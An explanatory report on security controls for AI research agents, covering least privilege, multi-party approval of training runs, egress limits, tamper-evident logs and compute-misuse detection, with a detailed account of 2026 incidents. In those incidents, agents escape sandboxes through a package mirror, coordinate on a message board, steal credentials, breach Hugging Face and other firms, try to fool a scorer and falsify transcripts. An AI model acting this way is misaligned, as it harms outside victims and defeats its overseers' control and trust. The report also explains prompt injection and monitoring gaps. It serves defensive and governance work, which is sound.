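# Minimum security controls for AI research agents: access, approval, network traffic and compute

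## What do AI research agents do, and what can they reach?

An AI research agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out AI research or engineering tasks with little human direction. It writes code, runs experiments, launches training jobs and reads the results, usually on the computers of the company that developed it. Those computers also hold the data, software and trained models that the company uses to build its next model. An agent that makes a mistake or is misused can therefore damage these as well as its own task.

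Security controls for research agents limit what an agent can read, change or start. The basic ones are narrow access rights, approval by several people before a large training run, restrictions on network traffic, logs that reveal tampering, and checks on what the processors are doing. Companies have long applied most of them to employees and ordinary software. How well they work for agents depends on how much work the agents do and which systems they access.

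### How much research agents do

In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates how often agents succeed. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that some of the rise could come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to hand over.

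Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and delivers their answers.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at list prices. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and that for more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. Runtime is a poor measure of quality, and some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop". But one person cannot follow that much activity as it happens, so the controls have to work without anyone watching.

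At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an internal agent writes more than half of the code in pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review), according to *Zero risk isn't the job* by Jason Clinton (2026), the company's deputy chief information security officer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's research Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI gives the result as 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, and notes that the ratings came partly from Claude. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, put Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate and judged AI help the likely cause of most of the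 speed-up. However, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

OpenAI's staff still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale or deploy a system, and high-level planning makes up a tiny share of what its agents write. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the best agents perform poorly on research questions without a clear target. Weak research judgement does little to reduce the security risk, though, because an agent needs the same access to run a bad experiment as a good one. Agents are also doing more work on shared systems. OpenAI's September report found that its agents mostly wrote code in January, but by August were also doing far more monitoring and technical help. Troubleshooting research infrastructure requires agents to see inside it, and they had become good enough at this that one support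 team stopped holding office hours.

### One task, from request to checkpoint

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out whether removing near-duplicate documents from the training data improves a small language model. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave, describes the core of the set-up in *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*. One computer runs the model, another runs the agent's loop, and a third executes the agent's commands. Redwood Research expects even careless companies to keep these three computers separate, because that is the convenient way to build such a system. The other parts in the example are ordinary machine learning equipment.

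**The harness and the model server.** The request goes first to the harness, the program that turns a model into an agent. (Redwood Research calls it the scaffold.) The harness combines the task, its standing instructions and any relevant documents into one text and sends it to the model server. The model server holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and sends back a reply. The harness finds a proposed action in the reply, such as a file to edit or a command to run. It has the action carried out, adds the result to the text and queries the model again, until the agent reports that the task is finished or gets stuck. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service in which the harness also writes every event to a log kept outside itself, so that a new harness can resume after a crash.

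The agent can read whatever the harness gives it. It cannot directly change the harness or the model server, because neither executes the agent's commands. To alter them, it would normally have to propose a code change that the company then deploys. The harness is also a natural place for a safety check. Before running an action, it can use a weaker but more trusted model to check whether the action looks safe, and then run the action, discard it or call in a human.

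The agent has the most freedom on the **execution machine**, where it can create and delete files, install software and run programs. Developers therefore make this machine a sandbox, an environment cut off from the host machine and most of the network. How isolated the sandbox really is depends on the credentials inside it and on egress, the network traffic that leaves it. Credentials are passwords, keys or tokens that prove to another system that a request comes from someone with permission, and any program in the sandbox can use them. Many agents can also read and post in the company's chat, wiki and code repository, which extends their reach to the people and programs that read those.

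Redwood Research points out that the phrase "the machine the agent runs on" blurs the difference between the machine that executes the agent's commands and the one that holds its weights. When Claude works on somebody's laptop, its commands run on the laptop while the weights stay in Anthropic's data centre, and the agent has no better route to them than an outside hacker. A research agent inside the company may execute its commands one network connection away from the weights.

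**The package mirror.** The agent needs a software library to compare documents. It downloads the library from the package mirror, which is the company's own copy of public software packages. The agent should have read-only access to the mirror. Even read-only access carries risk, because installing a package means running a stranger's code inside the sandbox.

The agent reads the training documents in the data store and writes a new copy there without the duplicates. If it has write access to the whole store rather than only its own folder, it can also alter the originals, which other teams use for training.

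Training takes more processors than one execution machine usually has, so the agent submits a job to a **job scheduler**, a program that queues work and assigns it to machines. Redwood Research expects this arrangement to become more common because cheap agent labour makes processors the scarce resource. The job is the most consequential thing the agent can start, because it may occupy many machines for days, it runs code the agent wrote, and it may carry credentials that the sandbox never held.

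During training, the job saves checkpoints to the **checkpoint store**. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights at one moment, which can be used to resume training or run the model. The agent loads the last checkpoint, tests it against a model trained on the original data, and reports to the researcher. Anyone with read access to a checkpoint can copy the model, and write access lets them replace it with a different one. Many experiments don't need the weights, because the agent can send its questions to the model server instead. Redwood Research prefers this where possible because a company can put any monitoring it likes on its own server, whereas someone who holds the weights can by default do what they want with them.

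### Why the stages form a supply chain

The experiment ends with a report, but its products may stay in use. If the cleaned dataset helped, the company may use it in its next large model. Other teams may import the agent's code, and the agent's test may become standard. The AI research supply chain consists of the data, code, packages, container images (ready-made bundles of software in which jobs run), experiments, evaluations and checkpoints from which a model is made. OpenAI's September report describes research similarly, as a sequence in which people design an improvement, write evaluations, build infrastructure, catch bugs during training and merge the winning ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the whole process.

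Tampering spreads along the same path. Someone who slips a few thousand altered documents into the cleaned dataset can change the behavior of every model trained on it. A tampered package runs in each job that imports it. A tampered evaluation can lead the company to keep a worse or more dangerous model because it scored well, even though nobody altered the model itself. The finished model may then become the next research agent or write training data for its successor, which brings the fault into the process that makes later models.

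Tools are also part of the chain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that a compromised tool can both run malicious code and feed text directly into the model's reasoning.

Most experiments lead nowhere, and most of what agents produce never reaches a major model, so a good place for a check is the point where experimental work enters a core training run. In a small-scale example from Anthropic, retold by The Rundown AI, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. A subtle change to a dataset is harder to notice than outright destruction, and can stay hidden until long after the agent's session has ended. By then, several models may depend on it.

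### Four sources of harm

An agent can do damage by mistake, without any attack. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, built an "AI scientist" that ran its experiments on the same machine as its own harness. Redwood Research reports that the agent once started too many processes, and another time used so much disk space that it crashed the computer. A proper sandbox would have confined these problems to one disposable machine.

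Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. This works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email with hidden instructions that direct the recipient's agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. A research agent faces the same risk from web pages, package documentation and datasets. If the planted text gets into the agent's stored memory, it can keep influencing the agent after the original source is gone. Clinton writes that models are getting better at resisting these attacks, but that some still succeed.

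People can also misuse an agent's access. An outsider might steal an agent's credentials, or an employee who isn't allowed to open the checkpoint store might ask an agent that is. Anthropic found the first risk in an early design of its agent service, which ran the code Claude wrote alongside the credentials. An attacker who obtained those credentials could have started new, unrestricted sessions and given them tasks. Because agents work quickly, they can do a lot of damage before anyone contains the incident. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute finding that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident.

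Finally, the agent itself may pursue a goal its developer did not intend. Training doesn't guarantee what a model will aim for in a new situation. The risk is higher in research settings because models there may not have finished their safety training, as OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Redwood Research describes two scenarios. In one, the agent copies model weights out of the company. In the other, it sets up an unauthorised internal deployment, for instance by writing its own harness without the safety checks and running it on the company's processors. Redwood Research thinks ordinary security can block the crude versions of both, and worries more about an agent that changes the company's code or infrastructure. In July 2026, around the time of an incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised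 its research infrastructure.

In practice it can be hard to tell which of the four is at work. Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that helped with security incidents and could read logs, post in the company chat and draft documents. In November 2025 the company moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident the agent noticed that it had found the cause and that no human had arrived, so it asked another agent, which had access to the code, to write a fix. This was useful, and nobody had told the agent to do it. The fix still went to a human for review, because the permissions did not depend on anyone predicting the behaviour.

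Access limits can prevent harm whatever the reason for an agent's action. Suppose an agent sends a command to delete a folder of checkpoints. It may have mistyped the folder's name or followed an instruction hidden in a package's documentation. A thief may be directing it, or it may be trying to get rid of a model it is meant to be compared with. If its credential lets it read and add checkpoints but not delete them, the storage system rejects the command in all four cases, and nobody has to identify the cause first.

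The refusal is possible because the task never required deleting anything. But the agent in the deduplication experiment has to write a dataset, and the permission it needs to do so would also let it write a poisoned one. Anthropic also has doubts about relying on narrow permissions alone, because they depend on an assumption about what a model cannot do with limited access, and models keep getting more capable.

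## Which controls make up the minimum, and when are they due?

In March 2024 a group of international scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed a red line for automated AI research: no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. They did not say what would count as meaningful approval. A year later the Safe AI Forum convened 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government for two days to work out some of the details. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) set out what the group broadly agreed on in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They come from American, Canadian and Chinese institutions, including Redwood Research, Mila and Fudan University.

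### What the workshop agreed on

The group saw two ways automated research could go wrong. In the first, companies under competitive pressure hand most of their software work to agents, and their staff gradually lose track of how the models are made. An agent with goals its developer never intended could then sabotage safety work. It might plant dangerous knowledge in synthetic training data, falsify a safety experiment, or choose not to report harmful behaviour by a model it is grading. It could also set up an unauthorised internal deployment and use the company's processors for unmonitored research. A rogue employee could cause much of the same damage.

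The other danger is that agents may improve models too quickly for safety measures and governments to keep up, which the paper calls adaptation lag. Theft also becomes more serious, because the thief could use a stolen model to build a better one without hiring a research team. Clymer and colleagues say they are highly uncertain whether rapid self-improvement will happen. They also accept that the spread of capable models might strengthen defences and make power less concentrated, but they want caution where models could cause an extreme catastrophe.

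Each danger has its own threshold. A developer reaches **Threshold One** when giving up agents in its internal software research and development would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. This research and development includes machine learning experiments, infrastructure and security engineering.

Agents cross **Threshold Two** if they can quickly bring themselves or other AI systems to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents must be able to do this with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training at the time, and with no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. The paper describes that amount of compute as "little", though few organisations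 could afford it. It also notes that agents may never cross this threshold.

Before Threshold One, developers should:

1. thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems and how they establish that those systems are safe, even when agents do most of this work;
2. have robust tools for detecting agents that egregiously misuse compute, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.

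Before Threshold Two, they should also:

3. rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally;
4. have security strong enough to stop outsiders, employees and AI systems from stealing critical AI software, such as model weights.

The paper calls the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so reaching one obliges nobody to act. They are meant to help researchers and policymakers talk about the same deadlines, and the paper recommends tightening controls gradually as automation grows. It also warns that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that began work when the paper appeared, in April 2025, should expect to finish after April 2027.

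### Has any developer reached Threshold One?

The definition compares two losses that nobody can observe directly. In simpler terms, a developer has reached Threshold One if half its researchers and engineers, working with agents, would get more done than all of them would without agents.

If output rises in proportion to staff, agents have to more than double what each person gets done for a company to reach the threshold. But research also needs processors, and where these are the scarce resource, losing half the staff reduces output by less than half. Suppose it reduces output by 30%. If agents multiply output by *u*, giving them up reduces output by a share of 1 − 1/*u*, which exceeds 30% once *u* passes about 1.43. A company could then reach the threshold with agents that raise its output by less than half, which may be well before they have automated "most" research in the everyday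 sense.

No developer has published either loss. Clymer and colleagues suggest some indirect indicators, which give mixed results so far. One is how much code agents write, and at Anthropic they already write more than half of the code in proposed changes. Another is whether agents can do tasks that take a human researcher weeks. OpenAI's agents, working unaided, still fail at most tasks of four to eight hours.

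Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, which can be met in two ways. The first is for a single model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline rate. Automation must be a plausible cause of a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further. Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 after readers pointed out that the wording was unclear.

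On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that one day earlier, in the system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The statements can both be true because the system card judgment covers a single model, while the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

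Letting expectations count makes sense because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed a previous significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't name the future models, the expected speed-up or the date. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing.

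METR's own estimate relies less on forecasts. It puts progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR used internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks and interviews with employees.

METR thinks AI help probably caused most of the increase. If it caused just over half, giving up agents would cut Anthropic's current pace of progress by about a quarter, and if it caused all of the increase, by about 47%. The true loss is probably larger, because Anthropic's staff were already using some AI help in the earlier period. Losing half the staff would cut the pace by up to half, and by less if processors are the bottleneck. The comparison is imprecise because the pace of progress and the productivity of researchers are different things, as Anthropic stresses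 in its policy. Still, it puts Anthropic close to Threshold One and quite possibly past it.

OpenAI is harder to place because its researchers use agents heavily, but hours of agent runtime don't show how much slower the company would be without them. Neither company appears to be near Threshold Two. Anthropic's faster progress still depends on its whole research staff rather than a handful of people with generic skills. Clymer and colleagues propose no metric for Threshold Two because they doubt that anyone can reliably forecast large capability gains more than a year ahead.

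For planning purposes, the recommendations attached to Threshold One are due now, at least at Anthropic. Because the controls take so long to build, a company that waited for proof that it had crossed the threshold would have them in place too late.

### From outcomes to controls

The paper's recommendations mostly describe results, such as being able to "detect egregious compute misuse", without specifying what engineers should build. The paper mentions monitoring, limits on the compute available to experiments and internal security measures as possible tools, but gives no details. Five basic controls follow from what a developer would need to achieve those results.

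**Detection of compute misuse** comes directly from the second recommendation. The developer has to know what its processors are doing and compare that with what people agreed to. In the deduplication experiment, the agent has permission to train one small language model. Someone should find out if the job runs three times as long as planned, or if the processors start answering queries to an unknown model. The paper is about large amounts of compute, so a minimum system doesn't have to catch small discrepancies.

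That comparison requires a record of what people agreed to, so the next control is **approval of large training runs**. A run can only be unauthorised if somebody is responsible for authorising runs. If an agent can approve its own request, every run it starts will look legitimate. Approval by one employee is better, but a rogue employee could approve a run by their own agent. Multi-party authorisation, which requires a set number of separate people to approve an action before it goes ahead, covers both cases. Requiring this for every small experiment would be excessive, so developers need a size above which the rule applies and a compute budget for everything below it.

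**Least privilege with scoped credentials** supports several of the recommendations. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its current task needs, for only as long as it needs it. A scoped credential is a key or token that is valid only for named actions on named resources, usually for a short time. An agent can't copy model weights that its credential doesn't let it read. If each agent also has its own identity, the job scheduler can tell which agent submitted a job. The paper also recommends a plan for restricting the access of an agent that behaves suspiciously and, if necessary, shutting the agent down. This is much easier when a company can cancel one agent's credentials without stopping the others.

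Some agents need to read weights, for example to test a checkpoint. Narrow access alone can't prevent theft through these agents, so the minimum also includes **restricted and monitored outbound traffic** to keep the weights from leaving. The usual method is an allowlist, which names the permitted destinations and blocks all others. This restriction also makes it harder for an outsider to give instructions to an agent they have hijacked.

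**Tamper-evident logs** follow from the first recommendation. To understand how a model was developed, people need a reliable record of the data, code and tests behind it. An agent that had sabotaged an experiment would have a motive to change that record. Clymer and colleagues require oversight to withstand agents that try to subvert it, unless the developer has strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy. A log that the agent can edit doesn't meet this standard.

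These controls cover only some of the paper's recommendations. A log can show which agent wrote a dataset but not whether the dataset is poisoned, and the paper also recommends that developers inspect training data and experimental code for sabotage. Nor do the controls cover telling a government about a new risk, which is a decision for the company's management.

The paper's timing also needs adjusting. It makes Threshold Two the deadline for protection against theft, but that threshold may be years away or never come. Narrow credentials and traffic restrictions are needed sooner, because detecting compute misuse already depends on knowing which agent did what. Agents also compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026, when no one had declared Threshold Two. The later deadline makes more sense for defence against the best-resourced attackers, because Clymer and colleagues expect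 it to take years and to go far beyond what leading developers do today.

### What later lists add and leave out

Three documents from the summer of 2026 cover similar topics. The Frontier Model Forum's June brief is about AI agents in general, including email assistants and browsing agents. It distinguishes deterministic controls, which enforce a fixed rule, from probabilistic ones, such as a classifier that flags attacks but sometimes misses them. It advises against relying on detection alone while research on prompt injection is immature, and favours limits that no text in the agent's context can override.

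The brief also relays a test, the "lethal trifecta", under which an agent is especially dangerous if it can access private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. One proposed rule is never to let an agent do all three. A research agent that reads an internal dataset, installs public packages and has an open internet connection would break that rule. Removing the connection would fix this and would probably interfere least with the experiment.

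The most detailed of the three is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which grew out of a meeting in Singapore in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Some overlap with the basic controls: agents should have least privilege and a traceable identity, their actions should leave an auditable record, and people should oversee the consequential actions. Under other principles, agents should withstand attacks and people should be able to understand their decisions.

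The remaining four principles also go beyond the basic controls. Validated deployment means testing an agent before release against criteria that suit its autonomy and setting. Multi-agent stability deals with failures that arise only when agents interact, such as one agent's error spreading to others. Runtime assurance means checking that an agent still behaves as it did when the company approved it, without relying on the agent's own account. Interruptibility requires that people be able to pause, stop or reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent be unable to interfere with the mechanism.

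The third document, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), sets requirements specifically for research workloads. OpenAI had started to implement them. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. The table compares the three documents on each of the basic controls.

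| Control | Frontier Model Forum, June | Singapore Consensus by Casper and Mindermann, July | OpenAI, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege and scoped credentials | Only the actions and resources an agent strictly needs; permissions that end with each task are still a research question | Permissions that change with the task; a verifiable identity for each agent; credentials that expire and that the agent can't pass on | Fewer standing privileges; stronger sandboxes for code that models write |
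| Approval of large training runs | User confirmation for high-stakes or irreversible actions; nothing on training runs | Human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions; nothing on training runs | No approval rule |
| Outbound traffic | A network egress policy; for riskier uses, outbound email only to approved recipients | Restricted network access for the agent's execution environment | Higher-risk workloads isolated from the internet, so that a single compromise doesn't open a way out |
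| Logs | Audit logs "where appropriate" | Automatic, tamper-evident logs that allow others to reconstruct what the agent did | Better collection and monitoring of security logs; nothing on tampering |
| Detection of compute misuse | Nothing | Monitoring for behaviour outside approved limits; nothing specific to compute | Monitoring of models' actions and reasoning; nothing on unapproved jobs |

All three documents support narrower access, isolation of the agent's environment, limits on network traffic and some form of logging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups behind the documents overlap. The head of the Frontier Model Forum sat on the steering committee for the Singapore Consensus, an OpenAI employee contributed to it, and Mindermann was also an author of the 2025 paper. The four controls are also long-established security practices, so any serious list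 would probably include them.

The gaps are more informative. None of the three has a rule that several people must approve a large training run, and none describes how to find processors doing unauthorised work. The second gap is striking because it was one of only two things that the 2025 workshop wanted in place before Threshold One. The likely reason for the gaps is that the Frontier Model Forum and the Singapore group wrote mainly for organisations that build or deploy agents as products, most of which never train a large model. That doesn't explain the gaps in OpenAI's case, because it was writing about its own research clusters. OpenAI did hold back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence about the model's behaviour, so somebody there had the power to stop a run. In its August post, OpenAI doesn't say who, or how many people have to agree before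 a run starts.

The documents also differ in what they assume about the agent. Clymer and colleagues want controls that hold even if the agent tries to undermine them. The Frontier Model Forum focuses on attackers who manipulate an agent, but notes that the same measures may help with accidents. The Singapore principles address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and explicitly exclude an agent that works exactly as built and effectively pursues the wrong goals.

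OpenAI's requirements come closest to the stricter assumption. It monitors for attempts to defeat safeguards, and staff who receive an alert about a critical security boundary are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This monitoring applies to reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and to every use of Astra with tools. The strictest security applies to Astra and to cyber-related work. A less capable agent working on an ordinary experiment may therefore get weaker protection, even if it can reach the same data.

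### Who has to follow them?

The 2025 recommendations are not binding on any company or individual, as the paper states. The Frontier Model Forum describes its brief as a preliminary overview. Casper and Mindermann describe the Singapore Consensus as "not a policy document", although the companion report draws on some legal requirements, including the EU's rule that high-risk AI systems must record events automatically. Including such a rule in the Singapore list doesn't extend it to research agents.

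Only OpenAI's August requirements bind anyone directly, and they bind only OpenAI, which chose to apply them to itself. Self-imposed requirements can still have real consequences. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, had committed the company to pause development if a model reached the critical level for cybersecurity, and in August OpenAI did pause part of its training. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and a requirement works only if it is implemented well. OpenAI had to tighten its network controls again after a lapse in September, and according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), training resumed on October 1.

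Anthropic's position is similar. It calls its scaling policy a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026). For a company at the acceleration threshold, the policy describes "eyes on everything", in which Anthropic would record critical development activity and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. This would cover much of the logging and oversight that the 2025 workshop called for. The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, it said it was still "evaluating the implications".

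## What went wrong when research agents got out of their test environments in 2026?

OpenAI set its August security requirements a few weeks after its agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The break-in was the most serious of several incidents in 2026 in which agents acted on the open internet without permission during tests or training. In some incidents the agents got past the barriers around their test environment, and in others the testers had left internet access open, by mistake or on purpose.

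OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, published in August, describes it almost hour by hour, in enough detail to match each step with the control that failed. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and relied on a sandbox to contain the agents. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but the agents could install software from a package mirror running on Artifactory, a commercial product.

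### May and June: notes on a shared service

The first signs came from ordinary training tasks. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task: filling in a spreadsheet from Google Drive files that it couldn't reach from its sandbox. The agent tried to make the package mirror fetch the files and failed, but left a file on the mirror. On May 12, an agent that lacked a protein database left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the mirror gradually became a message board.

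This was a failure of least privilege. Installing a package requires only read access, but OpenAI had given many jobs the same credential for the mirror, and that credential also allowed writing. Agents could leave files there without exploiting any flaw. The shared credential also connected runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the mirror. The mirror served as an indirect path, which is a route to a forbidden destination through a service the agent is allowed to use. The sandbox couldn't connect to outside sites, but the mirror could, and a flaw in it let agents pass requests through. On the same day, other agents reached Hugging Face through a second permitted service, which fetches web pages for research jobs. They found six credentials that users had accidentally made public and used them to create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence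 that this was connected to the July break-in, but its agents were already using strangers' Hugging Face credentials more than six weeks before it.

Around May 26, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw that agents were on the internet when they should not have been. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among the warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

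On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run used another flaw in the mirror to gain administrator rights from the shared credential, then created accounts that would let them keep their access. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about probing of the research network. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

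In this case the monitoring raised an alert, but the response to it failed. Agents also probe networks in hacking tests, so the alert may have looked less alarming than it would have elsewhere. OpenAI has since begun to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who decides whether to stop a run, which suggests that staff on call in June had little guidance.

### July: the rebuild and the break-in

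The agents kept their administrator access for more than a week. Late on July 4, they sent the mirror so much traffic that it stopped working, and staff repairing it found an unauthorised account and other signs of a takeover. OpenAI took the mirror offline and built a new one over July 5 and 6. It removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the functions that agents had exploited and limited the requests they could make. The tests resumed on July 7.

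The repair fixed the flaws OpenAI knew about, but agents could still reach the mirror, and the mirror could still reach the outside world. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the communication between agents was. Just after midnight on July 8 (all times are in UTC), agents reached the internet again through a different flaw, which the product's maker did not know about either. By that afternoon they had a new message board.

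On July 9, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine hosting its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet indirectly, through the mirror.

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access in several clusters of machines.

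Researchers from METR and Redwood Research studied how the agents organised this (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

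The two investigations differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes agents looking for the answers to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some of the agents also falsified parts of their transcripts.

OpenAI's account of its response has had less outside scrutiny. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studying the events of July 7 to 13, and did not examine the company's response or planned fixes. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, although a company has little reason to invent such failures.

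Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack while it was happening. The company already had systems that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had used them mainly on agents that help its staff write code, not on research runs like this one. OpenAI estimates, in hindsight, that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An alert might not have stopped the attack, though, because staff had let the run continue after the June alert.

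OpenAI's failure to act in May might also have affected how the agents behaved. The model behind most of the attack, an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, was partly trained while the message board and the internet route were open. OpenAI later found in a review that agents had sometimes earned credit during training for tasks they completed by going outside their permitted limits. Such credit can reinforce that behavior, so a hole in the sandbox can affect the next model as well as the current run.

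### The alert of July 19

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

At 12:03 on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package mirror. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own systems. At 14:43 they used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and soon after they had administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert, and most of the damage recorded that day happened during that time.

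Incomplete clean-up made the attack easier. Agents from an earlier run had left a stolen signing key, which can create valid credentials, in a part of the mirror that anyone in the environment could read. A different model found it and made itself an administrator. Agents had also tampered with the AI research supply chain on or after July 9 by replacing a trusted container image in the mirror with one of their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran the replacement.

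On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. When they called Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after a break-in and had found the address of OpenAI's mirror during its investigation. Hugging Face had detected the attack and published a warning before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

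OpenAI then blocked all outbound traffic from the affected research environment and, according to its account of its safeguards, paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later removed the mirror. High-risk code must now run in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network restrictions, so that breaking one should not be enough to get out. OpenAI also wrote new alert and halt rules.

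### One testing company, four developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. All six runs used test environments built by an outside company, Irregular.

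Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. No agent in these cases had to break out of a sandbox. In four runs, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data.

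Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry for Python software, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

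Neither company had verified that the machines were offline, and neither was monitoring the runs as they happened. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

In a later assessment, Anthropic reported one more case, in which the model was an early Claude Opus 4.6. It dated from January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because the first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

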